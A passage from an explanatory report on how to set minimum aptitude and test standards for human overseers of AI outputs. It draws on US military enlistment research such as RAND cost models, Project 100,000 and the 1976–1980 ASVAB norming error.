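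RAND's researchers used a simpler version with only one group. The Army's written and practical job test, the Skill Qualification Test, had a pass mark of 60%, which about 95% of noncommissioned officers could reach in several jobs. The researchers needed a comparable mark for a separate, hands-on test of tank crewmen, and they chose 50% using the officers' pass rate as a guide. This is sensible if the officers are competent. If the organisation has promoted people who can't do the job, the standard will reflect their weaknesses.

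The same difficulty applies to AI overseers. To form the two groups, an employer must already know who catches errors, and supervisors' ratings and years of service are poor guides to that. Comparing the best with the worst also makes the test look better at telling candidates apart than it is, because most candidates fall between the two.

### Putting a price on performance

Neither expert panels nor group comparisons take account of what a higher minimum costs. Industrial psychologists have used a simple formula for the gain from testing since the middle of the twentieth century:

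**gain per hire = validity × average test score of those hired × value of one standard deviation of performance**

The test score is measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. A common rule of thumb values one standard deviation of performance at 40% of salary, which is $20,000 for a rater paid $50,000 a year. If a company hires the top half of applicants, whose scores average about 0.80, a test with a validity of 0.31 brings in about 0.31 × 0.80 × $20,000 = $4,960 per rater per year, minus the cost of testing. With a validity of 0.22, the gain is $3,520. To find a minimum score, the company would also count the costs of recruiting and training, and raise the cut score until the extra cost equalled the extra gain.

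But salary is a poor guide to the value of an overseer's work, because a modestly paid person may be the last check on a very serious mistake. The military has the same problem with jet engine mechanics. Army researchers therefore asked experts how many soldiers at the 85th percentile of performance were worth a given number of average ones, and used the answers to calculate the value of a standard deviation in performance. The formula also adds up everyone's contributions, which assumes that one person's good work makes up for another's bad work. That assumption fails in a hospital, where one doctor catching extra errors does not make up for another approving a fatal dose.

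In their 1982 study of the infantry, David Armor and colleagues at RAND looked for the enlistment standard with the lowest cost per "qualified man-month", a month of duty after training by a soldier who could pass the Skill Qualification Test. This avoided putting a money value on performance. If the standard is too low, the Army pays to train people who drop out or can't pass the test. If it is too high, the Army spends more on bonuses and recruiters to attract scarce high scorers.

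The cheapest minimum score was 87 on the combat aptitude scale, which combines several ASVAB tests. The Army's actual minimum in 1982 was 85. The researchers had little confidence in their assumptions about recruiting costs, so they repeated the calculation with others. The cost per month changed considerably, but the best minimum always lay between 80 and 90. The result is less certain than that range suggests, because the model counted every qualified month as equally valuable, even when a soldier performed far above the pass mark.

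### The job-performance project

The Defense Department started a much larger project in 1980, after a scoring error had let in hundreds of thousands of recruits who would normally have failed. Until then, the armed services had justified their minimums mostly by showing that high scorers did better in training. Welsh, Kucinkas and Curran (1990), in *Armed Services Vocational Battery (ASVAB)*, reviewed 172 studies and found corrected correlations of 0.55 to 0.60 between test scores and final grades in technical training, and lower correlations with job performance. By 1980, even training results had become a weak criterion in the Army, because the Army was so short of people that its schools graduated nearly everyone.

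The National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994) describes the project, one of the largest studies of job performance on record. More than 15,000 troops took performance tests, many of them hands-on. On the hands-on tests, troops in Categories I and II scored about half a standard deviation above those in Category IV, with Category III roughly halfway between. A Category IV soldier with three years of service did about as well as a Category IIIA soldier with one.

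These results justified using the test but did not say where to put the minimum. Two contractors, with a committee of the National Research Council overseeing the technical side, built a model to compare costs and performance. It works as follows:

- It sorts recruits into 10 types by AFQT category and high school diploma, and jobs into 36 groups. The model has to decide how many recruits of each type to put into each group, which makes 360 numbers.
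- It predicts how well each type of recruit would do on a hands-on test in each year of a four-year term, and multiplies the score by the chance that the recruit is still serving. A recruit who scores 75 every year and stays all four years contributes 300 points. One who scores 65 but has only a 50% chance of serving the last two years contributes 195.
- It adds up the costs of recruiting, training and pay. High scorers get more expensive to recruit as the services take more of them.
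- It searches for the cheapest combination of recruits that meets the performance goal for every group of jobs.

The table shows how changing the assumptions affects the share of Navy recruits who, in the cheapest solution, have a diploma and score in the top half of the AFQT scale.

| Assumption | Share of recruits with a diploma and a score in the top half |
|---|---|
| Base case, with 1990 performance goals | 46.4% |
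| Unemployment rises from 5.3% to 7.0% | 50.8% |
| Training courses cost 25% more | 48.0% |
| Performance goals fall by 10% | 50.9% |
| Only length of service counts as performance | 24.1% |

When unemployment rises, high scorers cost less to recruit, so the best share of them goes up even though the work is no harder. Lower performance goals also raise the share, because a smaller Navy competes for fewer high scorers and pays less for each. The last row is the best argument for measuring performance, because if the Navy had counted only how long people stayed, the best mix in the model would have included about half as many high scorers.

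The model can also estimate the cost of a higher goal. Raising the performance of the Army's 1990 recruits by 1% would have cost about $66 million, or about 1% of what the Army spent on recruiting, training and paying them. The model cannot calculate how much the country values a slightly better army, so people have to set the goal, and the model then finds the cheapest way to reach it. The Defense Department had no procedure for setting the goal. The guidebook advised users to start from the performance of an earlier group of recruits generally considered satisfactory, and adjust from there. After a decade of measurement, the standard still depended on someone's judgement of what was good enough, but that person was now judging performance instead of test scores.

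The model's accuracy was mixed. Its recruits for all four services would have cost $161 million less than the actual recruits of 1990, a saving of under 1%. Its share of high scorers was close to the actual share in each service as a whole, but was within 10 percentage points in only 13 of the 35 job groups that could be compared. Either the model's data on individual jobs were poor or the services were distributing their recruits badly. Because the model works with averages, a group of recruits it selects would miss its goal about half the time, so an organisation that must not fall short would need to set a higher goal.

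### The enlistment limits

In 1980 Congress limited the share of recruits from Category IV to 25% for the first two years and 20% after that. RAND was still working on its study of the infantry, which in 1982 estimated that the cheapest mix was about 18% Category IV. Analysts gave Congress some advice, but the cap also came out of discussions with the services, so the 20% figure was not the result of a calculation.

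For decades the Defense Department's policy was a 4% limit, stricter than the 20% cap that many older accounts describe. Congress wrote the 4% limit into law in December 2023. Under the United States Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024), the Secretary of Defense may raise the limit to as much as 20% for a service that asks, and must then notify Congress within 30 days.

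The ban on Category V is a matter of policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026) cites a Defense Department regulation that sets the minimum at the 10th percentile. The table summarises the rules for active-duty recruits.

| AFQT score | Current rule | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 (Category V) | Not eligible | Defense Department policy |
| 10–30 (Category IV) | At most 4% of a service's recruits each year, or up to 20% with the Secretary's approval | Law |
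| 31 or higher | Required of applicants who did not finish high school | Law |
| 50 or higher (Categories I–IIIA) | At least 60% of a service's recruits should score this high | Defense Department benchmark |

Applicants without a diploma need a higher score because they are more likely to leave early. A recruit who will probably serve for less time has to be expected to perform better to justify the cost of training. The score predicts performance and the diploma predicts whether a recruit will stay, which is a reason not to rely on a single test when staying in the job matters too.

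Only the first and third rows set a minimum for each person. The other two set a limit or a goal for the share of people in a score range, so a recruit at the 25th percentile may get in one month and not the next. An organisation with many AI overseers could copy this design by setting a low absolute minimum and limiting how many people just above it work in any one team. This would fit RAND's finding that a team's average score predicted success better than its lowest score.

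A benchmark is less binding than a law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Army missed the benchmark in fiscal 2025, with only 56.5% of its recruits scoring in the top half, yet it exceeded its recruiting target. The Navy missed the same benchmark in the two previous years and met it in 2025, with 60.5%.

In practice, recruiting has often depended more on the labour market than on estimates of what jobs need. Category IV fell from 33% of recruits in 1979 to 1% or less from 1991, according to CNA, a defence research organisation. When Congress required the services in 1985 to say what quality of recruits they would need for the next five years, they gave figures very close to their 1984 recruiting results. By 1992, 75% of recruits had a diploma and a score in the top half. In the 1994 volume, Armor and Charles Roll found little basis in research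 for such a high share and concluded that the services had followed the rule "more is better". A company that can attract excellent candidates could likewise raise its minimum for overseers year after year without any evidence that the work requires it.

### Working back from tolerable harm

A standard for overseers can start from the number of errors an organisation will accept. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a year, of which 200 contain serious errors, and the organisation decides that at most 40 of these may get past the overseer. The overseer must then catch at least 160, or 80%. The limit of 40 is a judgement about harm, like the performance goals in the military model, but it is easier to debate than a percentile on a reasoning test.

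A simple test has 20 seeded errors and a pass mark of 16, or 80%. If the errors are equally hard to catch, this test fails about 37% of people whose true detection rate is 80% and passes about 5% of those whose rate is only 60%. The table gives these percentages for longer tests and different pass marks.

| Seeded errors | Pass mark | People who catch 80%: share who fail | People who catch 70%: share who pass | People who catch 60%: share who pass |
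|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 (80%) | 37% | 24% | 5% |
| 20 | 14 (70%) | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| 50 | 40 (80%) | 42% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 36 (72%) | 6% | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | 80 (80%) | 44% | 2% | less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 72 (72%) | 2% | 38% | 0.8% |

On a test with 20 errors, lowering the pass mark from 16 to 14 passes most of the good candidates who would otherwise fail, but it also passes five times as many of the weakest. A longer test can reduce both kinds of mistake. With 50 errors and a pass mark of 36, only 6% of people who catch 80% of errors fail, and only 5% of those who catch 60% pass.

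Lengthening the test while keeping the pass mark at 80% does not help people who are exactly at the standard, because they score below 80% nearly half the time, however long the test is. The longer test does exclude almost everyone below the standard, and people comfortably above it almost always pass. For example, someone who catches 90% of errors passes the 100-error version with a mark of 80 about 99.9% of the time. If 40 missed errors a year is a firm limit, a mark of 80 is the right kind to use. The lower mark of 72 would pass 38% of people who catch 70% of errors, and each would miss about 60 errors a year.

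Comparing the cost of rejecting more candidates with the harm from missed errors can help an organisation choose between the marks. Suppose half of all candidates catch 80% of errors and half catch 60%. If the test contains 20 errors and the pass mark is 16, about 7% of those who pass are from the weaker half, and the organisation has to test 2.9 candidates for each one it hires. If the pass mark is 14, the weaker share rises to 21%, but the organisation has to test only 1.7 candidates per hire. A weaker overseer misses 80 errors a year instead of 40, so the stricter mark prevents an average of 5.6 serious errors per overseer per year. The stricter mark is worth using if preventing those errors is worth more than the cost of finding and testing 1.2 extra candidates per hire. It almost certainly is for errors in insulin doses, but it might not be for minor mistakes in a chatbot's style.

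At the system's normal error rate of 2%, candidates would have to review 5,000 outputs to encounter 100 errors. Planting errors more densely makes the test shorter, but it also leads candidates to expect errors and probably improves their scores. As a compromise, an organisation could test in stages. It could give everyone 20 errors, turn away those who catch 12 or fewer, and give the longer test to the rest. The first stage would remove 58% of the people who catch 60% of errors on average, but only 3% of those who catch 80%.

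The test also needs a limit on false alarms. In the example, 9,800 of the 10,000 outputs are correct. An overseer who wrongly rejects 5% of them will reject 490 good outputs a year, about three for every error caught. The test needs many correct outputs to detect this. An overseer with that false alarm rate has about a 60% chance of accepting all the correct outputs if the test includes 10, but only about a 5% chance if it includes 60.

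## Project 100,000: recruits admitted under lowered standards, 1966–1971

The most direct way to find out what a minimum score achieves is to admit people who fall below it and see how they do. The US military did this during the Vietnam War. Between October 1966 and December 1971, Project 100,000 admitted 341,127 men who did not meet the military's earlier standards. About 91% of them fell short on the mental tests. The other 9% had physical problems, and most of these men were over- or underweight. Bateman's dissertation, *Project 100,000*, gives a slightly higher total of about 346,000.

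Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, presented the project as a way out of poverty. *One-Third of a Nation* (1964), a report by the President's Task Force on Manpower Conservation, had warned that over a third of young men did not qualify for military service, and that these men came disproportionately from poor families. Congress refused to fund a plan to give rejected men remedial lessons and minor medical treatment. McNamara instead had the services lower their entry standards and use their existing training budgets, which they could do without asking Congress.

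McNamara thought poor men failed the aptitude tests because the tests reflected the language and classrooms of better-off Americans. In the speech announcing the project, he said these men were "not brain-poor at birth". He thought they would succeed with a good teacher, self-paced lessons with pictures and sound, and more practical work. If training can replace aptitude, an employer choosing AI overseers should spend money on courses and set no cognitive minimum.

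The project changed the standard less than its reputation suggests. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Project One Hundred Thousand* (1968), the share of recruits from Category IV rose from 16.6% in the year before the project began to 23.7% in its first year. Most of the new men scored in the lower half of that category. The new men's median reading level was sixth grade, compared with nearly eleventh grade for other recruits, and 43% had finished high school, compared with 76% of other recruits.

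### How the recruits did

*Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026) brought together the research on the project, most of which had appeared in technical reports that few people read. The table compares the project's men with groups that the services chose to represent recruits admitted under the old standards. E-4 and E-5 are pay grades, roughly those of a corporal and a sergeant.

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
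|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Repeated part of basic training | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Passed job training, among those who passed basic training | 90% | 96% |
| Received a minor punishment without a trial, within about two years | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Faced a court-martial, within about two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached E-4 or higher after 19–24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |
| Reached E-5 after 19–24 months | 13.6% | 29.3% |

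About 85% of the project's men passed both basic training and training for their first job, compared with 94% of other recruits. The old standard therefore reduced failures, but it turned away many more men who would have passed than men who would have failed. Anyone who failed job training could try another job, so the military did not lose all of those recruits.

The comparison groups included some Category IV men, because the old standards had let some in. The table therefore understates the difference between low and average scorers. But it is a good guide to what happened when the military lowered its standard, which is the more useful comparison for deciding where to set a minimum.

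Pass rates also depend on how badly an organisation needs people. Between October 1966 and June 1969, 5.4% of the project's men failed basic training. In the following year, as the United States began to withdraw from Vietnam, 12.4% failed. The failure rate in the comparison group rose too, from 2.5% to 4.4%. Early discharges increased at the same time, which Warne attributes to the military's falling need for men, and this may have affected training as well. An employer that badly needs overseers could likewise report a high pass rate because of that need.

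The table's misconduct figures are a weak argument for an aptitude test, because the project's men differed from the others in schooling as well as in test scores. *The Adaptation of Naval Enlistees Scoring in Mental Group IV* (Plag, Goffman and Phelan, 1967) found no clear link between aptitude scores and disciplinary trouble among sailors who had joined before the project. But most of the low scorers in that study came from near the top of Category IV, so they were not typical of the project's men.

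The same Navy study counted a sailor as effective if he completed his enlistment and his commanding officer recommended him for another. By this measure, 75% of sailors who scored exactly at the 50th percentile were effective, compared with 69% of those at the 29th or 30th and 58% of those at the 25th or below. Plag and colleagues then used low scorers' schooling, expulsions, arrests and test scores to predict which of them would do well.

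Among men at or below the 24th percentile, one who had finished high school with no expulsions and at most one arrest had a 78% chance of being effective. One who had left school by eighth grade, with an expulsion and at least two arrests, had a 19% chance. A minimum based on the test score alone would have rejected both, even though the first was about as likely to be effective as the average sailor. The predictions are rough, with a correlation of only 0.31 between predicted and actual effectiveness.

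### Trying to train aircraft mechanics

The services assigned most of the project's men to jobs that were fairly easy to learn. About a third of those in the Army went into combat jobs, and many others became cooks, supply clerks, drivers, mechanics or telephone linemen. High pass rates in these jobs are weak evidence of whether good teaching could make up for low scores, as McNamara believed. A Navy trial used a skilled trade to test his belief.

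The Navy chose 30 of the project's men to train as airframe mechanics, who repair the structure of aircraft. Their IQs were between 85 and 90 (on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15), above the project's median of 83. They had to pass three courses in turn. The first two were abstract, but the last included a good deal of practical work that seemed to suit them. The Navy expected extra help to get them through the theory, after which they would do better at the practical work.

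A third of the men had to repeat the first course, and more than 85% had to repeat each of the other two. Even with extra instruction and time, six of the 30 failed the final course, while the usual failure rate for the whole sequence was 1.2%. With only 30 men in the group, the true failure rate for such men could be from about 8% to 39%, but even 8% is more than six times the usual rate.

On some measures of job knowledge, the men scored more than two standard deviations below ordinary trainees, whose average IQ was about 110. The gap was smaller on practical tasks such as metalworking and could have been due to chance. After the men had spent seven months in aircraft maintenance, their supervisors rated them 0.8 standard deviations below their colleagues. This difference was large, but with so few men it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052).

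Still, 24 of the 30 completed the training, so the trial does not show that low scorers cannot learn a skilled trade. But the Navy had to repeat a great deal of training, and the resulting mechanics probably did the job less well.

*Progress Report on HumRRO Research on Project 100,000* (McFann, 1969) describes Army experiments that compared how recruits from the top, middle and bottom of the AFQT scale learned tasks ranging from the lever-pressing test that Fox and colleagues reported to plotting positions on a map. Each recruit had his own instructor, who broke the lesson into small steps and corrected mistakes at once. The researchers had designed the teaching for the low scorers, so the conditions were about as favourable to McNamara's theory as possible.

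Depending on the task, the low scorers needed two to four times as much training time as the high scorers, and up to six times as much prompting. On some tasks, most of them showed no sign of mastering the material in the time available. But they varied widely, and some did very well.

The results of the map-plotting task best support McNamara. When an instructor lectured, the low scorers appeared unable to learn the task. When the researchers switched to video, practical exercises and immediate feedback, many of them learned it, although they took about six times as long as the high scorers, who learned equally well either way. A course that works for able trainees can therefore be useless for others, and an employer who tests people after a bad course may blame them for failures caused by the teaching.

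Low-scoring recruits did less well in ordinary Army courses. In a sample of courses for combat support jobs, 98% of recruits in Category I graduated at the first attempt, as did 89% of those in Category III, 76% of those between the 16th and 30th percentiles, and 52% of those between the 10th and 15th. The last figure comes from 25 men, so the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 72%. McFann adds that most recruits eventually passed.

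The services also ran reading classes, which lasted a few weeks or months. More than 80% of the men in these classes reached the target, a fifth- or sixth-grade reading level, but the classes did little to improve their later job performance. Because the classes were short and the target was low, this result is poor evidence about what a longer or more ambitious course might do.

Warne calls the project the largest demonstration that the training theory is wrong. The strong form of the theory, that good teaching removes the gap, failed wherever anyone tested it properly. The map experiment gave fairly good support to a weaker form, that better teaching helps more people meet a fixed standard. Warne has developed an online intelligence test and so has an interest in concluding that such tests matter. Because the men had less schooling and read poorly, the results cannot show how much of the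 gap was due to general mental ability. Whatever the cause, an employer can use the score to decide whom to train, since it predicted who would need more time.

### What supervisors' ratings missed

In 1968 the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that supervisors had rated more than 90% of the project's Army men excellent in conduct and efficiency after about 16 months of service. McNamara had ordered the services not to tell supervisors which men belonged to the project, so supervisors were probably not inflating the ratings out of sympathy for men with low scores. On this evidence, lowering the standard had done the Army almost no harm.

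A large study of four Army jobs produced different results. *Marginal Manpower* (Taylor and Vineberg, 1971) reports tests of about 1,600 tank crewmen, vehicle repairmen, supply clerks and cooks. The researchers paired each Category IV soldier with a higher scorer who had spent the same length of time in the job. They collected supervisors' ratings, gave a multiple-choice test of job knowledge, and watched each man do the work in a test lasting up to five hours.

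In one task on the repairmen's test, the researchers prepared a tank with leaking oil seals and told the soldier only that oil was coming out of the grill doors. He had to find and repair the leak, and he earned a point for each of the 19 necessary steps he did correctly. The full test had 13 such tasks and 176 steps.

Supervisors rated most men in every aptitude group satisfactory, and Taylor and Vineberg found that these ratings did little to distinguish one soldier from another. Work samples distinguished them much better. In all four jobs, men with higher aptitude scores did better on the samples at first. Work sample scores rose with experience, from about half the points in the first nine months to between 74% and 85% after more than five years, but the gap between the aptitude groups generally remained for roughly the first five years.

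After that, the gap closed for tank crewmen and repairmen but not for cooks or supply clerks. (Warne says it closed for cooks rather than repairmen, but the curves that Taylor and Vineberg fitted for cooks do not meet.) The gap in job knowledge did not close in any of the jobs.

Even in the two jobs where the gap appeared to close, the catching up is doubtful. The fitted curves for tank crewmen do not meet until about 25 years of service, and few men had served that long. The equation behind the curves also gives both groups the same maximum score, so the curves must eventually converge regardless of the data. Experienced men scored highest in these two jobs, so the gap may have closed partly because the better soldiers had little room left to improve on the test.

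The researchers compared different men at different stages instead of following the same men over time, so the weakest low scorers may have left the Army or changed jobs before their fifth year. Warne cites a later report from the same study that judged this an unlikely explanation for why low scorers caught up. But soldiers with more than five years in a job had joined under the older standards, before Project 100,000 existed, and the project's own men might not have caught up as well.

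Taylor and Vineberg used their results to suggest a minimum level of performance for each job. After 30 months, nearly all soldiers scored within a fairly narrow band, and the researchers treated the bottom of that band as just acceptable. This minimum was 71% for tank crewmen, 75% for repairmen, 56% for cooks and 54% for supply clerks. Like any pass marks based on current staff, these rest on the assumption that experienced soldiers are good enough.

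By this standard, the average cook in either aptitude group was acceptable from the start. In tank crews, the average higher scorer was also acceptable from the start, but the average Category IV crewman took about five years to become acceptable. The project's men usually served two years or less, so by this estimate the average one in a tank crew would have left before reaching the standard, though his supervisor would probably have rated him satisfactory throughout.

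Supervisors' ratings did show a difference between the groups among the Navy's aircraft mechanics, as did officers' ratings of sailors in the earlier Navy study, though the gap there was small. Promotions, which also depend partly on superiors' judgement, separated the groups more clearly. One likely reason is that supervisors can give any number of good ratings, while promotions are limited. An employer who asks managers to rank overseers may therefore learn more than one who asks whether each is satisfactory.

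Ratings missed much of the difference even in jobs where a sergeant could taste a bad meal or see that a tank still leaked. They are likely to miss more in AI oversight, where supervisors seldom see the errors that get through.

### IQ and death rates

People at the time called the recruits "McNamara's morons". A 2015 book by Hamilton Gregory gives 71 as the lowest IQ in Category IV. Warne corrects this to 81, the IQ at the 10th percentile of a bell curve, where Category IV begins. An IQ of 71 is at about the 3rd percentile. The table gives the scores of the men who entered under the lowered mental standards.

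| AFQT percentile | Approximate IQ | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 31 or higher | 93 or higher | 0.2% |
| 21–30 | 88–92 | 2.4% |
| 16–20 | 85–87 | 31.9% |
| 10–15 | 81–84 | 61.9% |
| 9 or lower | 80 or lower | 3.6% |

About 96% of them therefore had IQs between 81 and 92. These figures are converted from percentiles on the AFQT, which in the 1960s tested vocabulary, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and mechanics, so schooling affected the scores. The few men in the bottom row were admitted because an examiner believed that nerves, a language barrier or deliberate failure had lowered their scores. Examiners probably misjudged some of these men, and Warne suggests that some of the stories of hopeless soldiers may be about them.

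Many accounts also say that the project's men died at a much higher rate than other soldiers. Gregory's figure of 5,478 deaths, or 1.6%, came from an unnamed insider, and nobody has been able to verify it. According to an unpublished report, 0.4% of the men who joined in 1969 had died by the end of 1970. At that rate, about 1,365 of all the project's men would have died, a total Warne considers probably too low.

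The best comparison of death rates covers Marines. In a sample of the project's Marines who joined for two years between October 1967 and February 1968, 4.82% died, compared with 4.17% of other Marines who joined in March 1968. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .207). If the p-value is for a two-sided test, the data are consistent with a death rate anywhere from about 9% lower than other Marines' to about 40% higher. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the project's Marines died at a higher rate or at the same rate.

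The Marine comparison does not settle what happened across the services. By 1968, about 38% of the project's men had gone into combat jobs, compared with 30% of the comparison group, so a larger share of them may have been in danger even if they were no worse at staying alive. Warne argues that most of the project's men almost certainly never served in Vietnam, since the Army never had more than 20% of its manpower there. But that figure counts only the soldiers in Vietnam at one time. If each stayed for one year of a two-year term, about 40% of two-year soldiers would have gone. Warne may still be right that most of the project's men did not go, but the figures do not make it certain.

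### Two readings of the same results

Thomas Sticht, a psychologist who worked on the Army's research at the time, views the project favourably. About nine in ten of the men who finished basic training also passed their job training. In every service, at least three-quarters avoided disciplinary action. In 1983, 8,262 of the project's recruits were still serving, and almost a fifth of them had reached senior ranks where they supervised dozens or hundreds of people. On this view, the old minimum had kept out many men who could serve satisfactorily, and employers should ask whether their own minimums do the same.

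Critics point out that the project's men failed job training two to three times as often as other recruits and faced courts-martial about twice as often. The 90% pass rate supports both sides, because most of the men passed but 10% failed, compared with 4% of other recruits.

Both readings are accurate, and the choice between them depends on the consequences of failure. The Army could move a man who failed one course into an easier one, so a 10% failure rate was only a nuisance. If people instead failed on the job, while approving insulin doses, a 10% failure rate would be intolerable.

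Other criticism concerns who bore the risks of the war. *Project 100 000*, an article on the website of the US Vietnam War Commemoration, reports that historians have mostly been critical of the programme, and that some call it shameful because it sent a disproportionate number of minorities into combat while many white men from better-off families got deferments. Over a third of the project's men were Black, compared with 11% of Americans. This objection is serious, but it does not bear on whether the men could do the work.

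Dawson (1995), in *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps*, argues that the project explains at most a small part of the disorder in the Corps at the end of the war, although many Marine officers blamed it. The project's men got into trouble slightly more often than other Marines, but there were too few of them to have had a larger effect. Discipline was at its worst around 1974 or 1975, after the project's last recruits had left or re-enlisted. The Corps had also taken far more low scorers in the Second World War and Korea without such disorder.

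Dawson thinks that the Marine Corps would have had to lower its standards anyway, because the war had made good volunteers scarce. The burden fell mainly on a training system that was already overstretched. He found no sign that Marine units had to simplify their tactics, but he accepts that in a few cases the failures of individual men probably led to their own deaths and those of other Marines. A force can remain about as effective as before while a few of its weakest members do great harm.

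McNamara's larger hope was that service would improve the men's later lives, but the results were poor. In the early 1970s, veterans from the bottom of Category IV were about as likely to have a full-time job as similar men who had not served, and they earned somewhat more. By 1986–87, 16% of the project's veterans in a follow-up study were unemployed, compared with 3% of nonveterans, and the veterans who worked full-time earned 28% less per hour. Yet half of the veterans said the military had helped them in life, and only 14% said it had harmed them. The men were not randomly assigned to serve, so nobody can say whether service caused the later difference.

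The lack of random assignment affects nearly everything known about the project. Most of the studies were small and local, and researchers used terms such as "Category IV" and "New Standards men" interchangeably, although they describe different groups. The Pentagon lost interest after McNamara left in 1968, and some studies never appeared. Some able men failed the test on purpose to avoid the draft, and Navy and Air Force recruiters reportedly coached others to score badly so that they would count towards the quota. Both practices would make low scorers look more capable than they were.

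Pressure from above may also have influenced the ratings. Janice Laurence and Peter Ramsberger, who wrote a 1991 book on low-aptitude recruits, suspected that the monitoring was meant to prove McNamara right. That would be another reason to discount the glowing ratings of 1968, though Warne points out that many of the technical reports were unflattering. A scoring error between 1976 and 1980 later gave the military an unplanned second look at low-scoring recruits.

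### Simple and complex oversight

The project's men could mostly handle simple jobs but had more difficulty as the work became more complex. A high minimum for cognitive ability would therefore turn away many people who could do simple oversight, such as checking a chatbot's answers for banned words. Employers would do better to test applicants on the task itself, and on reading where the job involves text, since about one in seven of the project's men read below a fourth-grade level.

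The airframe trial is closer to the work of an engineer who reviews an agent's code, because both require theory as well as practical skill. It suggests that employers who hire people of much lower aptitude for such work and rely on training to make up the difference will spend far more on training and still have more failures.

A job can also look simpler than it is. The project's men could master routine tasks with enough practice, but they remained behind in job knowledge. Warne notes that this would have been a handicap when something unusual happened. An overseer's routine work is approving correct outputs, which almost anyone can learn to do, so someone who can do only that may look competent for months before an unusual case arrives.

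One remedy from the 1960s does not carry over well to AI oversight. Military researchers recommended placing low scorers in practical jobs with little reading and a lot of supervision. Many AI overseers read all day, and their job is to supervise. If a second person has to check everything an overseer approves, the employer might as well give that person the job.

Slow learning is a bigger problem when the work keeps changing than when it has to be learned only once, as a cook's job did in 1968. Suppose a new version of an AI system comes out every eight weeks, and a quick learner needs one week to learn what mistakes it makes. Someone who needs four times as long, the upper end of what the Army's researchers found for training time, would spend half of every cycle catching up.

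The project's results apply mainly to people between the 10th and 20th percentiles. They are relevant to a company that recruits raters from the general public, but a hospital cannot use them to determine whether a doctor at the 95th percentile would catch more errors than one at the 80th.

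## A scoring error that lowered the standard, and today's preparatory courses

Four years after Project 100,000 ended, the US military lowered its standard again, this time by accident. From January 1976 to September 1980, a scoring error gave weak applicants much higher percentiles on the ASVAB than they had earned. The services enlisted hundreds of thousands of people they had meant to turn away, and for years nobody knew which recruits they were.

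### How a test is normed

A raw score, the number of questions someone gets right, means little by itself because one version of a test may be harder than another. Norming produces a table that converts each raw score into a percentile in a fixed reference group. For the AFQT, this group was the roughly 11.7 million men serving in the US forces on 31 December 1944. A recruit at the 30th percentile in 1960 should therefore have been about as able as one at the 30th percentile in 1950, even though they answered different questions.

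Researchers could not give each new test to the men of 1944, so they gave one group of people both the new test and an old one that already had percentiles. Half the group took the old test first, so that practice would not favour either test. They then matched each score on the new test to the old-test score that had the same share of the group at or below it, a method called equipercentile equating. If 20% of the group score at or below the 17th percentile on the old test, and 20% get 31 or fewer questions right on the new one, then 31 correct answers count as the 17th percentile on the new test. The method works only if the old percentiles are sound and people try equally hard on both tests.

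### A rushed introduction

*History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery* (Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues, 1980) describes how the Pentagon hurried the test into use. In May 1974 the Pentagon decided that all the services should share one battery, and wanted it ready by September 1975. The Navy asked to wait until June 1976 to check first whether the scores predicted success in its training schools. The Army complained at the last minute that the questions were too hard, and the Air Force had to stop the printing. The test was normed in October 1975 and came into use on 1 January 1976.

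The norming had several weaknesses. Researchers compared recruits' scores with one old test and applicants' scores with another and, unlike earlier researchers, did not trace either comparison back to the 1944 group. Some examiners may also have allowed too little time. People who run out of time get fewer answers right, so a table based on their scores rates modest raw scores too highly.

Each version's table was based on only 460 to 610 people. Chance alone could misplace the 17th percentile by three or four points in a sample of that size, but the actual error was several times larger. A bigger sample tested in the same way would probably have given the same wrong answer.

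Boyer (1981), in *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted*, prints the faulty percentiles beside the corrected ones. The table shows some of them.

| Correct answers out of 70 | Percentile reported | Corrected percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 26 | 17 | 12 |
| 31 | 30 | 17 |
| 35 | 42 | 23 |
| 39 | 49 | 31 |
| 45 | 65 | 47 |
| 60 | 92 | 84 |

Applicants without a high school diploma needed to reach the 31st percentile. The faulty table let them do so with 32 correct answers, when they should have needed 39.

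### Four years of doubt

In April 1976 the committee of officers and psychologists responsible for the test noticed that the services were taking in more recruits from Categories I and II than before. It suspected that either the norms were wrong or applicants had already seen the questions. The number of recruits in Category IV had stayed the same or fallen, so most of the committee concluded that the lower part of the table was correct. But the Category IV figures came from the same table, which would place fewer recruits in that category if it inflated low scores.

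Analysts at CNA, then called the Center for Naval Analyses, disagreed. In July 1976 they reported on 3,300 Marine recruits who had taken both the new battery and an older Army test, and found that the new percentiles were too high along the whole scale. The committee corrected the upper part of the scale and made only small changes to the lower part. A later CNA study called the result "a negotiated position between divergent analyses".

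People who trained the recruits had noticed too. According to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, General Robert Barrow told the analyst Bill Sims that recruits with the best scores ever were "slow, really slow". The instructors saw a change in the whole intake that the official scores had hidden, although supervisors' ratings are poor at telling individual soldiers apart.

The Marine Corps raised its own pass marks in November 1976, and the Navy tightened its screening the following April, but the official percentiles did not change. Pressure for a new norming faded in early 1978, after an Army analysis found that the Marines' proposed table would qualify about the same share of Army applicants as the official one.

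In 1979 Sims gave Marine recruits the new battery together with the AFQT version that the services had used from 1960. This much more direct comparison showed a large error at the low end. The committee found no obvious flaw in the work but thought the error too big to accept without replication. The Army Research Institute then tested applicants, and the Educational Testing Service tested high school students.

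Each of these groups had a different weakness. Applicants might have seen the new questions, which would make the new test look too easy. Recruits had already passed an entrance test, so few of them were very low scorers. The students were young, and most were not trying to enlist. By the spring of 1980 all three studies had found that scores at the low end were too high. They differed on the size of the error, but no single weakness could explain why all three found one.

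Correcting the low end meant disqualifying applicants soon after the draft had ended, so the services had a reason to hesitate. Fischl and colleagues ask whether the need for recruits influenced the 1976 decision, and report that the Army's representative flatly denied it. Their history is a weak test of that denial because they had served on the committee themselves.

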